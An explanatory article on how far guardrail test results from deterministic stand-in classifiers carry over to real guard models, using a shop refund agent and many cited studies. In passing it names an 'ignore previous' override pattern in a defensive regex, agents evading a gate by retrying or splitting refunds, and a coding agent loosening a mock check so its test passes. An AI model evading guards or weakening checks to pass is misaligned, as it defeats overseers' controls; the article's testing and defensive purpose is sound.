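# Do safety results from deterministic stand-in classifiers transfer to real models, and what must be re-run before deployment?

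## What is a deterministic stand-in classifier, and why do safety studies use one?

A guardrail is a safeguard around an AI system, made up of a classifier, which judges the system's inputs, outputs or planned actions, and the code that acts on the classifier's verdict. In many products the classifier is a trained model, often a language model. A deterministic stand-in classifier is a much simpler component, such as a list of forbidden phrases or a file of prepared answers, that replaces the trained model during a test. "Deterministic" means that the same input always produces the same output. Researchers and engineers use stand-ins because trained models are slow, cost money to run and can label the same text differently on two occasions. After the test, someone has to decide which results still hold with the real model.

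### One refund, from proposal to log

Suppose a shop runs a support agent, a language model that can use tools as well as write replies. One tool issues refunds. A customer writes that a £60 kettle arrived broken and asks for the refund to go to a different card from the one they paid with. The agent proposes a call to the refund tool, with the order number, the amount, the card and a short reason in plain English.

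The guardrail's code holds that call before it reaches the payment service and sends the details to a guard model, a trained model that only classifies. The guard model returns a score, where 1 means certainly improper, and the code flags any call that scores above the shop's threshold of 0.70. If the score is 0.83, the code withholds the refund and queues it for a human colleague. If the score is not above the threshold, the code forwards the call. Either way, it logs the proposal, the score, the verdict and the action.

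Judging and acting are separate jobs here, as they are in the specialist literature. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison the testing firm ran in partnership with NVIDIA, the guard model makes the judgment, while "guardrails" means the wider system of rules and filters. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) proposes the same division for robots, with one layer that assesses risk and another that enforces. A small piece of code connects the two. Guard models return their verdicts in different formats (compact JSON, the words "harmful" or "unharmful", a yes/no score), so Artificial Analysis had to convert each one into a safe/unsafe label before scoring, and a deployed guardrail needs the same conversion.

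### Counting the mistakes

The guard model can pass an improper refund, which is a miss, or flag a proper one, which is a false positive. Suppose the shop's staff check 1,000 proposed refunds by hand and find 50 improper ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper refunds | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Proper refunds | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| All refunds | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 19 of 950, or 2%. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, here 5%, and it strongly affects how many of the flags are correct.

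Moving the threshold changes both error rates. If the shop lowered it from 0.70 to 0.50, the guard model might flag 45 of the improper refunds and 57 proper ones, for a 90% detection rate and a 6% false positive rate. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a fraudulent refund costs the shop compared with an annoyed customer.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor substitute for these two rates. It is 97.1% in the table, but a guard model that never flagged anything would reach 95%. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns against accuracy for this reason. A detection rate quoted alone can mislead just as badly. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that go rogue partway through a task, a pattern-based guard caught 86% of the rogue cases but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones. A language model acting as judge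 caught 95.4% of the rogue cases and flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones.

What the tester counts as one item also matters. *DreamGuard* (2026) treats an agent's whole run as one item, which counts as flagged if the guardrail steps in at any point. Counting the same runs step by step could give different rates. In the shop, one item is one proposed refund.

### What a stand-in fixes in advance

The simplest stand-in is a keyword rule or a regular expression, which is a more flexible pattern for matching text. The team decides beforehand exactly which strings count as harmful. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, built four small fake chat services, none with a language model behind it, to find out which defences close which known weaknesses of language-model applications. One returned a fixed refusal whenever a request matched any of eight regular expressions, including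 one for the phrase "ignore previous". The counts never varied across 40 runs, and Maiorano asks readers to treat them as a baseline for static targets, not as a forecast of what happens when attackers vary.

A fixed rule is a stand-in only if something else will do its job after launch. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles a company's written policy into rules that check an agent's tool calls. Those rules are the intended product, so testing them at least measures the component that will ship. On the paper's benchmark, the rules needed no model calls at run time, compared with 347 when a language model did the checking, and there was no significant difference in how many tasks the agent completed.

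Other studies use a fixed set of test inputs. A program generates as many as the tester wants by filling gaps in sentence patterns, and labels each one. Metere (2026), in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, sent 1,600 such messages, half legitimate and half adversarial, through the author's own security-hardened agent software, and reported that it caught every harmful message with no false positives. Metere describes these templates as in-distribution, roughly meaning that they resemble the cases the software was meant to handle, and used ten language models for a separate test of generalisation.

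A scripted agent gives the guardrail the same behaviour to check in every run. In the shop, a short program would propose the same refunds in the same order each time, without a language model. In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) had a similar mock backend that could replace the model in their harness (the software that runs a test and records it). They used it to check the orchestration, record format, analysis and redaction, but excluded its results from their findings as "artifact checks rather than empirical model evidence".

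Replay is closer to using a real model, since the prepared answers can come from an actual run. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that records each time an agent calls its model, calls a tool or picks a route. A developer can later run new code live while the model's old answers are served from the record. In one of the six test incidents, a refund tool paid out a sum equal to the order's identification number. When the recorded answers are replayed, the test fails on the faulty refund tool and passes once the tool has a cap. The models in all six incidents were simulated, and Chawla and Koul say that the results validate the mechanism but do not measure fault detection in general. Replay also fails when the agent makes a call that was not in the original run, because the record has no answer for it. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore requires an explicit rule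 for unmatched calls.

The most abstract stand-in uses a random number generator to apply error rates that the tester has assumed, without examining the content. The program already has each item's label, so it can flag harmful items with a probability of, for example, 0.90 and harmless items with a probability of 0.02. A fixed starting number, the seed, makes the sequence repeatable. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, assumed these rates for a language-model judge that gives a second opinion on suspicious agent runs. When Dubey measured a real judge, the corresponding rates were 0.548 and 0.052.

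### Test doubles in ordinary software

Programmers were replacing awkward components in tests long before guard models existed. Martin Fowler's essay *Mocks Aren't Stubs* (2007) sets out the usual vocabulary, taken from Gerard Meszaros. The general term is "test double", after the stunt double in films. A dummy fills a slot and does nothing. A fake, such as an in-memory database, works but takes a shortcut that makes it unfit for production. A stub returns canned answers, a spy is a stub that also records how other code called it, and a mock is programmed with the calls it should receive.

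Under that scheme, a phrase list is a fake guard model and a replayed response is a stub. Mocks are also useful for guardrails, because the order and number of calls can be what needs testing. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from payments. A mock bank times out on the first request and authorises the charge on the second. Correct code stops there, while faulty code sends a third request. Both versions report a successful payment, so a test that checks only the outcome passes both. The fault is detected only because the mock checks for exactly two calls. A shop could write a similar test to confirm that its code calls the guard model once for every refund, before any money moves.

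A stand-in classifier produces a detection rate in the same format as a real classifier's, so the rate can end up in a summary without anyone noticing that it came from the stand-in. This is an important difference from other stubs. Nobody who tests a shop with a stubbed mail service would quote the stub's delivery rate as the mail provider's.

### Why testers accept the substitution

The first reasons to use a stand-in are speed and cost. A single call to a small model on a laptop took about three seconds, whereas Chawla and Koul replayed all six of their incidents in 3.5 milliseconds without calling a model. At that speed, a team can run the whole set on every code change. Running out of budget can also distort results. In *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026), which tested automatically written detection rules, the first series of runs used up the day's language model allowance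 after the second of five repetitions and produced misleading numbers, so the series had to start again with a larger allowance.

Exact repetition is even more useful for debugging. If a test passed yesterday and fails today, a developer wants to be sure that the code caused the failure. In the same study, a deterministic target gave identical verdicts every time, while a target running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash let through one extra borderline attack in one of the five repetitions. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a language model at temperature zero to classify add-on packages for agents and still found 11 cases whose label changed between runs. It attributes such changes to rounding in the graphics processors and to variation in how the provider serves the model, and adds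 that a provider may update a model without changing its version name.

The third advantage is that the right answers are known. Real refunds come without labels, so somebody has to investigate each one, and some frauds are never discovered. *Veritas-RPM* (2026), which filters false alarms from remote patient monitoring, treats known answers as the main advantage of simulation. Its 98 synthetic cases were all false alarms by design, so the correct response was always to suppress the alert. This gives a clean reference standard, but a program that suppressed every alert would have scored perfectly on it.

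Stand-ins also prevent tests from causing harm. Fowler's example is a program that emails customers when an order fails, which nobody wants to test on real customers. The risk is greater with agents because they take actions. *SafeHarness* (2026) simulates all its tools so that no harmful operation reaches a real system, and *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, gives each test case its own mock toolkit. These substitutions replace the services around the agent but keep the language model, so they lose less realism than replacing the judge. Testers often have no practical alternative. Ning and colleagues cite a finding by Spadini and colleagues that 83% of tests with mocks arise where the real dependency is hard to set up, unreliable or unavailable.

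### What the shop's 100% refers to

The shop's team wants to test its refund guardrail before paying for a guard model. It writes a stand-in that returns "flag" whenever the reason for a refund contains a listed phrase, such as "different card" or "a manager already approved this". The same people then write 200 test cases, 100 improper refunds and 100 proper ones. The stand-in flags all the improper refunds and none of the proper ones, the code blocks every refund that was flagged, and the test report shows a score of 100%.

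That result supports a mechanism claim, a statement about what the surrounding system does once it has a verdict: when the verdict is "flag", the payment service receives no request and the log gains an entry. The tempting alternative is a deployment claim, a statement about how often the guardrail succeeds or fails in real use, for instance that it stops nearly all improper refunds. A line of arithmetic separates the two:

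share of improper refunds stopped = detection rate × share of flagged improper refunds that the code blocks

Both factors were 1.00 in the test. The first depends on the phrase list and on 200 sentences written with that list in mind. The second depends on the shop's own code and should carry over to a real guard model, at least if the verdicts arrive in the form the code expects. With the guard model from the table above, the same code would stop 80% of improper refunds.

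The same problem appears in published work. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) derived five fixed rules from past incidents in which an AI system had turned internal errors into plausible-looking output. The rules caught all six known cases and raised no false positives on four clean ones, but they caught none of four cases of a new kind. Wu's rules are part of a working product, not stand-ins, but a team that had seen only the results on the known and clean cases would have drawn the same conclusion as the shop. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), which adds hard-coded checks to an agent's actions, lists as a limitation that the checks were "evaluated on the same task set", and says that the cleaner test would be to freeze the checks and run them on new tasks.

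A detection rate also depends on the traffic, so using a real model does not settle the deployment claim either. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested one production guard model, Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B, on two datasets. The model flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and 54% of a set of attacks that hide instructions in the data an agent reads, at similar false positive rates (9% and 10%). The shop would therefore have to measure its guard model on refunds.

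## What can a test with a stand-in prove, and which faults can it not see?

A test with a stand-in can prove that the code around the classifier correctly handles every answer the classifier could give. That result carries over to a real guard model because it doesn't depend on which classifier gives the answers. The proof does not cover the steps that turn a refund into a question for the model or the model's reply into a verdict, so there can be faults in those steps even when the test score is perfect.

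### Every verdict, one at a time

The shop wants its refund guardrail to follow two rules: a block stops the refund, and so does an error. To test them, the team programs the stand-in to return one prepared answer per run and replaces the payment service with a spy that counts the requests it receives.

| The stand-in returns | The code should | Requests to the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 0.20 | Forward the refund | 1 |
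| A score of exactly 0.70 | Forward the refund | 1 |
| A score of 0.83 | Withhold the refund | 0 |
| A network error | Withhold the refund | 0 |
| Nothing for ten seconds | Withhold the refund | 0 |
| "This refund looks fine to me" | Withhold the refund | 0 |
| NaN | Withhold the refund | 0 |

The last row would catch a bug in the shop's code. NaN, short for "not a number", is a value that programs produce for calculations such as zero divided by zero. A NaN score is never above the threshold, so the code would forward the refund. Safer code forwards a refund only if the score is a number from 0 to 0.70.

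The code only compares the score with the threshold, so testing one value on each side and the threshold itself covers every score between 0 and 1. Let V be the set of everything the classifier could return, and let f be the code that turns a verdict into an action. The team checks that f(v) = withhold for every v in V except a valid score of 0.70 or less. Any classifier C behind the same interface returns a member of V for each refund x, so f(C(x)) follows this rule whether or not C is accurate.

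For the same reason, the proof doesn't show how much fraud gets through. A classifier that scored every refund 0.20 would satisfy both rules and stop no fraud. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) found that enforcement helps little when the verdict is poor. Its agents had to report a count when a tool had failed without an error message. With no guard, they reported a wrong count in 74.0% of those runs. With a language-model judge that had no extra evidence, the count was wrong in 71.7% of runs when the judge only gave advice and in 70.8% when the harness blocked on its verdict. When the harness acted on a separate check of the count, only 1.7% were wrong.

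*What Can Be Enforced?* gives a formal version of the argument, using the example of an assistant that sends emails and transfers money. A gate, meaning code that allows or stops each action, can enforce a daily cap on transfers to one recipient by looking up data. It can't look up whether an email contains personal information, so a fallible judge has to decide. The paper proves its guarantee for a gate that receives correct answers to such questions. With a fallible judge, the gate's reliability also depends on the judge's miss rate and false positive rate.

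The proof also applies only to rules that an action can visibly break. The shop can prove "no refund after a block", but not "every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation email", because the gate has to allow or stop the refund before any email exists and cannot take the money back afterwards.

The guarantee is valuable within these limits. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found that in 20% to 78% of runs, depending on the model and the tasks, agents without a guardrail broke rules that code could have enforced. Hard-coded checks prevented those violations by construction. *NOMOS* repeated its banking test with a second, unrelated agent model, and its gate again cut successful attacks to exactly 0%.

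A zero of this kind follows from the test's design, and a careful paper says so. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), which studies which rules a program can check without a judge, describes a preliminary run on synthetic data. The gate in that run automated a check only if the check matched a reference judge on a held-out set, and it caused no missed violations. The paper therefore says that the safety property holds "by construction rather than empirically", and no claim in its main text relies on the run.

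### What the proof assumes

A stand-in has to cover every output the real classifier can return, and those outputs differ from product to product. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures, the guardrail can pass a tool call, block it or send the agent corrective feedback. If the agent uses up its retries, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a human. A test of this design must include sequences of results, such as two rounds of feedback followed by a network error.

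*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a guardrail that checks for passwords, personal data and company secrets in what programmers type into coding agents. A language model answers "allow", "block" or "review". The code blocks the prompt if the model takes longer than ten seconds, the connection fails, the reply is not valid JSON or the reply contains an unknown decision. Engineers call this design fail-closed.

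The test must also use the same code path as the product. The main model returned valid JSON for 834 of the 927 prompts in Park and colleagues' final set. Their fail-closed rule, read literally, would have blocked the other 93, but the evaluation used a fallback parser to extract verdicts from those replies. The reported false positive rate of 3.0% therefore applies to the system with the fallback. If invalid JSON was equally common for harmful and harmless prompts, strict blocking would have raised that rate to about 13%.

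Fail-closed rules do not help when a reply is well formed but wrong. *Governed MCP* (2026), which puts checks on an agent's tool calls into the operating system, denies a call when the judging model is unavailable. The paper states that this guarantee does not cover "garbage-but-confident" output, for which the system relies on other defences, including a calibration check of each model at start-up.

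Finally, there must be no way around the gate. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of rules for coding agents, describes a pattern meant to block `git reset --hard`, a command that discards a programmer's uncommitted changes. The pattern matched only when "reset" came directly after "git", so it missed the same command with an option added, `git -C <path> reset --hard`. The shop would have a similar gap if its agent had a second tool that issued store credit without calling the guard model.

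Agents can also get round a gate by trying again. One design in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* accepted only counts that had passed the check, but left the rejected count visible to the agent. Between 0.5% and 24.8% of the faulted runs still ended with a wrong count, depending on the model, because agents kept making new queries until one passed. In the shop, an agent might respond to a block by splitting a £60 refund into two of £30. The code would handle each verdict correctly, but the customer would still get the full £60.

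A scripted agent that proposes the same refunds in every run never changes its next proposal in response to a block. *What Can Be Enforced?* leaves such reactions out of its basic proof and needs a separate model for them. *Reason Less, Verify More* limits its guarantee to the blocked action, since an agent may fail to recover and never finish the customer's task.

### A broken agent that passed the whole suite

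*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail what its simulated tests caught and missed. The paper studies agents rather than guard models, and examines how often five open-weight models choose the right tool and give it the right input in chains of up to eight calls, where an early mistake can make every later call wrong.

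Before using its budget of model calls, one study ran its whole pipeline on six simulated policies, which are scripted agents with known behaviour. If the pipeline works, its estimates should match the settings in the scripts. This test exposed seven faults in the harness. For example, the harness allowed unequal numbers of retries in the two conditions being compared, and it attributed errors in choosing a tool to the wrong cause when they followed an earlier mistake in the chain. Faults like these are hard to find with a real model, because nobody knows the correct estimate in advance.

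The same suite passed an agent loop that could not have worked with a real model. A language model has no memory between calls, so the loop has to add each tool's result to the conversation before it calls the model again. This loop never did, so a real model would have had to choose its next step without the result of the last one. The mock backend still gave the right answers because it read the current state from a stored context object instead of the message history.

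A refund guardrail can fail in the same way. Suppose the stand-in receives the refund as a data record and checks the card field, while the real guard model receives a written prompt. If a mistake in the prompt template drops the card field, the stand-in will still catch changed cards, but the guard model's prompt won't show that the card changed.

The code that extracts the answer from a model's reply can also fail. Noorain and colleagues ran their models' saved replies through an earlier version of this code and found that it would have failed on 319 of 394 replies from Qwen3.6-27B (81%). That would have made Qwen look like one of the worst models in the study, when it was one of the best, with no errors in 298 steps of its own free-running chains under the corrected code.

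In a fail-closed guardrail, a parser fault like this could look like good performance. If 81% of replies were unreadable regardless of whether the refund was proper, the code would block at least 81% of improper refunds even if the guard model recognised none of them. It would also block at least 81% of proper refunds, so the false positive rate would reveal the fault, but a test containing only improper refunds can't measure that rate.

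Noorain and colleagues found two further problems that were not coding errors. One was a comparison with the wrong reference value, which made no difference in tasks that only copied a number but would have given wrong results in tasks that changed it. The other was that the test could not distinguish a model that often corrected itself from one that never did. Each tool calculated its output with hidden constants, so an agent that had gone wrong once couldn't work out the later correct values, and the scoring accepted nothing else. The scripted agents recovered anyway because they could read the correct answers directly, but real models could not. None of the real models' 580 wrong steps with a following step led back to the correct path, and only 0.0058 such returns were expected by chance.

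They conclude that "simulated validation certifies only the channels it exercises". Their simulation showed that the pipeline could recover the settings in the scripts, but not that it built prompts properly or passed tool results to the model. They add that no out-of-band simulation, meaning one that gets its information by a route a real model doesn't have, could show either of these things. The findings come from one group's pipeline on artificial tasks, so the counts don't indicate how common such faults are elsewhere.

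As a partial remedy, the shop could write a stand-in that receives only the finished prompt, with nothing passed out-of-band, and returns raw text for the normal parser to read. If the template dropped the card field, this stand-in would miss the changed card and the test would fail. The test still couldn't show whether a real guard model understands the prompt.

### When rules and test cases come from the same list

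The shop's team wrote its test refunds with its own phrase list in mind, so only a bug in the matching code could have lowered the perfect score. The test is circular because its cases share the assumptions of the rules they are supposed to test.

Circularity is harder to spot when several people and a long process separate the rules from the test. Three teams divided the work on *Veritas-RPM*, the system for filtering false alarms from patient monitors. The first built a list of 98 false-alarm patterns from published research, real monitoring records and about 285 cases from an industry partner. The second used the list to generate synthetic patients, and the third evaluated the system. But each entry on the list also named the system component responsible for handling it, and the first author worked on both the list and the medical thresholds for those components.

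The paper describes the evaluation as a test of "internal architectural validity rather than an estimate of real-world deployment performance". It also states that the method removes any mismatch between the test data and the system's assumptions, which will not happen with real patients. The system suppressed 82 of the 98 false alarms (83.7%), with a perfect score in five of its six specialist areas, but one of those five areas had only two cases and another had only three. With two cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 34% to 100%.

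Failures in this test are much stronger evidence than passes, because the data was built around the system's own categories and so favoured it. When two or more specialist components disagreed, the conflict-resolution step suppressed only 21 of 30 false alarms, and in three cases that combined a sensor problem with a medical condition, the system suppressed none. There is little reason to expect it to handle conflicts better on a ward.

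The study's finding that the system left no case undecided should carry over to real patients, because the system's last step must either suppress an alarm or escalate it. This is a claim about the mechanism, so it doesn't depend on whether the choice is right. The 83.7% figure describes only the synthetic cases, and the paper describes a planned follow-up on 200 real ones.

To separate the test from the rules, Park and colleagues divided their 2,000 prompts by template family, so that prompts differing only in a name or a number stayed on the same side of the split, and froze the policy before the final run. These steps guard against a policy tuned to particular sentences. The system made no mistakes on a hidden set of 217 prompts, and on the larger final set it missed 13 harmful prompts and wrongly stopped 17 harmless ones. However, all the prompts came from the same project, so the test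 can't show what programmers at another company would type.

### Mocks that run but misrepresent the component

Even when the code path is right and the test cases are independent, the stand-in may behave differently from the component it replaces. To study this problem in tests written by language models, Ning and colleagues took 165 sets of tests for real Java and Python projects, removed the parts that define and check the mocks, and asked six language models and three coding agents to fill them in. They compared the results with the reference versions.

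Tests that ran often used unfaithful stubs. For Python, about 86% of the coding agents' test cases passed, but their stubs scored an average of only 49 out of 100 for matching the reference, a score that accounts for both missing and superfluous entries. The exact value a stub returns was the hardest part to reproduce. The name of a call appears in the code under test, but the value it returns, such as the verdict in a guardrail test, does not, so whoever writes the stub has to know how the real component behaves.

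The coding agent wrote a stub for Apollo, a configuration system, that always returned true. The original returned true only for one particular combination of inputs, but the test still passed with the stub. If the shop's stand-in always returned "flag", a test of "no refund after a block" would likewise pass, while every other branch of the code would go untested.

The checks on a mock can also become too weak. The original version of a test for the tracing tool Zipkin required exactly two calls to a certain function. The coding agent first wrote a check for one call, and the test failed. It then changed the requirement to "at least once", which made the test pass but left it unable to detect extra calls. In another test, for the database library MyBatis, the original required that the program never call a particular function, and the generated version omitted that requirement. The shop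 has a similar rule that the code must never call the payment service after a block. Without a check for that, a test could pass because the log contains "blocked", even if the payment still went through.

Ning and colleagues planted single faults in the code, such as a duplicated, missing or forbidden call, and kept those that the reference tests caught only by checking how the program used its mocks. Generated tests that passed on the correct code caught an average of 70.85% of these faults in Java and 85.87% in Python. The reference tests score 100% by design, so the percentages show how much checking was lost, not how many faults the tests would find in practice. Many of the differences between the generated and reference mocks let faults through, so the mismatches in the matching scores can't all be dismissed as adequate alternatives.

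### What a stand-in leaves unexercised

A team can script some of a real model's awkward behaviour, such as a late reply or a broken line of JSON, and the argument from all possible verdicts requires it to. Such a test shows what the code does when the problem occurs. It can't show how often the problem will occur, and it includes only the problems that someone thought of. An ordinary stand-in that returns a clean verdict leaves all of the following untested:

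- Prompt construction. A phrase list needs no instructions, but a guard model depends on them heavily. With Park and colleagues' full written policy, the main model stopped 96.5% of the harmful prompts. With the same content in JSON format it stopped 92.7%, and with a one-line instruction 60.1%.
- Truncation. A phrase list can read a refund history of any length. A language model has a limit, and if the code cuts the history to fit, the part about the new card may disappear. The model can then return a perfectly valid verdict on an incomplete case, which no fail-closed rule will catch. A reply can also break off before the verdict.
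- Parsing. The stand-in's author chooses a format the code can read. The four real models that Park and colleagues tested returned valid JSON in 84.5% to 100% of cases, using the same policy.
- Refusals. A general-purpose language model may decline to process an abusive message even when its job is only to classify it. Strict code would treat the refusal as malformed text and block. A fallback parser that searches for a verdict word could read "I can't allow this" as "allow".
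- Timeouts. A phrase list answers almost instantly, so the time limit never matters unless the test forces it to. Park and colleagues' main model took 0.67 seconds for a typical prompt, but one in twenty took about 2.4 seconds or more. With a limit of two seconds instead of ten, a fail-closed guardrail would have blocked those prompts whatever they contained.
- Rate limits. A phrase list has no daily allowance. On the free service that Noorain and colleagues used, some models had a limit of 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) a day, which the researchers could discover only from the error messages. One model completed no tasks at all because the pilot runs had used up its allowance. Park and colleagues' policy takes about 1,200 tokens per check, so the same allowance would run out after at most 166 checks, and a fail-closed shop would then issue no more refunds that day.

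## How far do the results depend on the error rates assumed for the classifier?

The results depend almost completely on the assumed error rates. When a random number generator stands in for the guard model, the simulation only calculates what the tester's chosen error rates mean for the whole system, so its results can be no better than those rates. The results also depend on assumptions the tester may never write down, for example that two guards fail on different items, or that harmful items are as common in real use as in the test. Changing one of these assumptions can turn a result of 1% into 10%, or 99% into 1%.

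*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains a typical simulation. A short program assigns each layer of protection a detection rate for each kind of request, such as 0.98 for an access control against unauthorised retrieval, and multiplies the miss rates of the active layers. A comment in the code labels this an independence assumption, and the text explains where it fails. For instance, if an input classifier can't parse transliterated Telugu, the output classifier probably can't either.

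### Two guards that miss the same refunds

Suppose the shop adds a second guard model and blocks a refund if either model flags it. Each model misses 10% of improper refunds. If the misses are independent, the pair misses 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. The general formula needs one more number, φ (phi), the correlation between the two guards' misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both guards miss exactly the same refunds. With m as the miss rate of each guard:

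joint miss rate = m² + φm(1 − m)

At φ = 0.5, both guards miss the same improper refund 5.5% of the time (0.01 + 0.045). The second guard misses 55% of the improper refunds that got past the first, even though it misses only 10% overall. If we don't know how the misses are related, the joint rate could be anything from 0% (the guards never miss the same refund) to 10% (they always do). *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives the formula for guards with different miss rates: p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)). The joint rate can never exceed the lower of the two miss rates.

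Two guards' misses are correlated if some refunds are harder to judge than others, even if the guards share no code or training data. Suppose one improper refund in five is hard to judge, and each guard misses half of the hard ones, independently of the other guard, and none of the easy ones. Each guard then misses 10% of improper refunds, but a quarter of the hard ones get past both guards, which is 5% of all improper refunds.

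Measured figures for pairs of language models are close to that. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) ran four language-model judges and a set of 174 text-matching rules on 560 harmful agent actions. Two of the judges each missed 10.5%. They jointly missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.43. The rules and one of those judges jointly missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. Adding the rules to a judge therefore helped far more than adding a second judge.

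That doesn't make rules plus a judge a safe default. On a set of cloud and infrastructure cases that the rules did not target, the rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions, so they let through about half of what the judge missed. Nobody in the study was trying to evade the guards, and Yang notes that the data revealed no correlation between rules and judges but did not establish independence. Improving one layer can also fail to improve the pair. An extra pack of cloud rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but it caught none of the harmful actions that three judges and the original rules had missed.

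The miss rate also depends on whether actions escalated to a human count as misses. One judge in the study sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human reviewer. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those actions count as caught and 9.8% if they count as not stopped. Counting every escalation as caught in a simulation assumes that a reviewer exists and gets each one right.

A second guard also adds its own false positives. If each guard wrongly flags 2% of proper refunds, the pair flags between 2% and 4%, or 3.96% if the errors are independent. Those limits hold when both guards see the same refund. In a real stack, the layers often run in sequence, and a layer that rewrites the text changes what the next one receives. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each layer of a seven-layer stack separately and predicted from the combined results that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but the assembled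 stack refused 83%.

### Fifty checks in one task

A refund needs one check, but an agent that reconciles a month of returns might call tools 50 times, with the guard checking every call. If the false positive rate is 1% per call and the errors are independent, the share of harmless tasks that the guard interrupts at least once is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

To bring that down to 1%, the shop would need a false positive rate of about 0.02%, or one wrong flag in 5,000 calls. So a rate that looks excellent in a test of single calls can still make a product very annoying to use.

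The share of harmless tasks interrupted also depends on whether false flags occur independently. At a 1% false-flag rate, a harmless task with 50 calls receives half a false flag on average. The guard interrupts 50% of these tasks if none receives more than one false flag, but only 1% if it flags either every call in a task or none.

Real errors probably lie between these extremes, because the calls in one task have a lot in common. Suppose the guard wrongly flags one call in five when the customer writes in Welsh, and never otherwise. If 5% of tasks involve Welsh, the average false positive rate is still 1%, but the guard interrupts only 5% of tasks. A simulation with independent errors would overstate the interruptions about eightfold. It would also fail to show that customers writing in Welsh get an average of ten false flags per task, and that trying again won't help them.

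Assuming independent errors also makes the guard look too good on harmful tasks. If a fraud takes five steps and the guard detects each step with probability 0.80, independent errors would mean it misses all five only 0.03% of the time. If the guard doesn't recognise this kind of fraud, missing one step makes it more likely to miss the next, and the figure could be as high as 20%.

The scoring can add to this. *DreamGuard* counts one intervention anywhere in a run as a catch. Under that rule, a guard that flagged 1% of calls at random would "catch" 39% of harmful runs of 50 calls. It would also flag 39% of harmless runs of that length, so the catch rate has to be reported with the false positive rate for whole runs.

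*AgentGuard* (2026) measured the effect on whole tasks, instead of calculating it, by adding a step-by-step guard to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and testing it on 100 tasks. The guard refused something it should have allowed in 58 of 300 runs (19.3%), and completion of harmless tasks fell from 49% to 42%. The fall is smaller than the refusal rate, perhaps because many of the interrupted runs would have failed anyway. A simulation that treats every interruption as a lost task would overstate the fall in completion in a case like this.

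### One harmful item in ten thousand

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. With base rate π, detection rate d and false positive rate f:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for monitors that try to predict harmful behaviour by agents. It reports this quantity at a chosen base rate because a benchmark contains a far higher proportion of harmful cases than real use would. The table applies the formula to one million items, using a classifier with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate.

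| Base rate | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99.0% |
| 1 in 20 | 47,500 | 9,500 | 83.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The classifier is the same in every row. Many test sets are half harmful and half harmless, and in a simulation that copies this mix, 99% of flags will be correct. In a shop where one refund in 10,000 is improper, staff would find one real case in every 106 flags.

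*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) is about predicting violent crime, but it proves a bound that holds for any yes/no classifier. At a base rate of 1%, the detection rate must be at least 99 times the false positive rate for at least half the flags to be correct. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it must be at least 9,999 times as high, so a classifier that detects 95% of harmful items could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless item in 10,500.

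The formula predicts real results well if its error rates are right. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) ran one detector, not a guardrail, on three pools of data. On two pools where positives were common, its precision averaged 95.5%. On the third, where 10.5% of the items were positive, precision was 18.3%, and the formula had predicted 17.7% from that pool's own base rate and detection rate. The prediction was less accurate in *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026), which looks for bad practice in automated software workflows. The classifier's benchmark error rates predicted 77.9% precision on historical data, but the false positive rate was higher there than on the benchmark, and precision was 71.7%.

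*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors in tests were false, meaning they came from safe runs. That share will be higher in a product where harmful runs are rarer than in the study's data, if the monitors' error rates stay the same.

A guardrail with low precision can still be useful if responding to a flag takes little effort. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which deals with fraud by cloned voices and faces, gives the example of a callback before a large transfer, which may be worth making even if many of the alarms are false. It also suggests checking only the decisions that matter most, which raises the base rate among the items checked. If the shop checked only refunds to a different card, and 1 in 100 of those was improper, about half of the flags would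 be correct, but everything else would go unchecked.

### The same refund, twenty times

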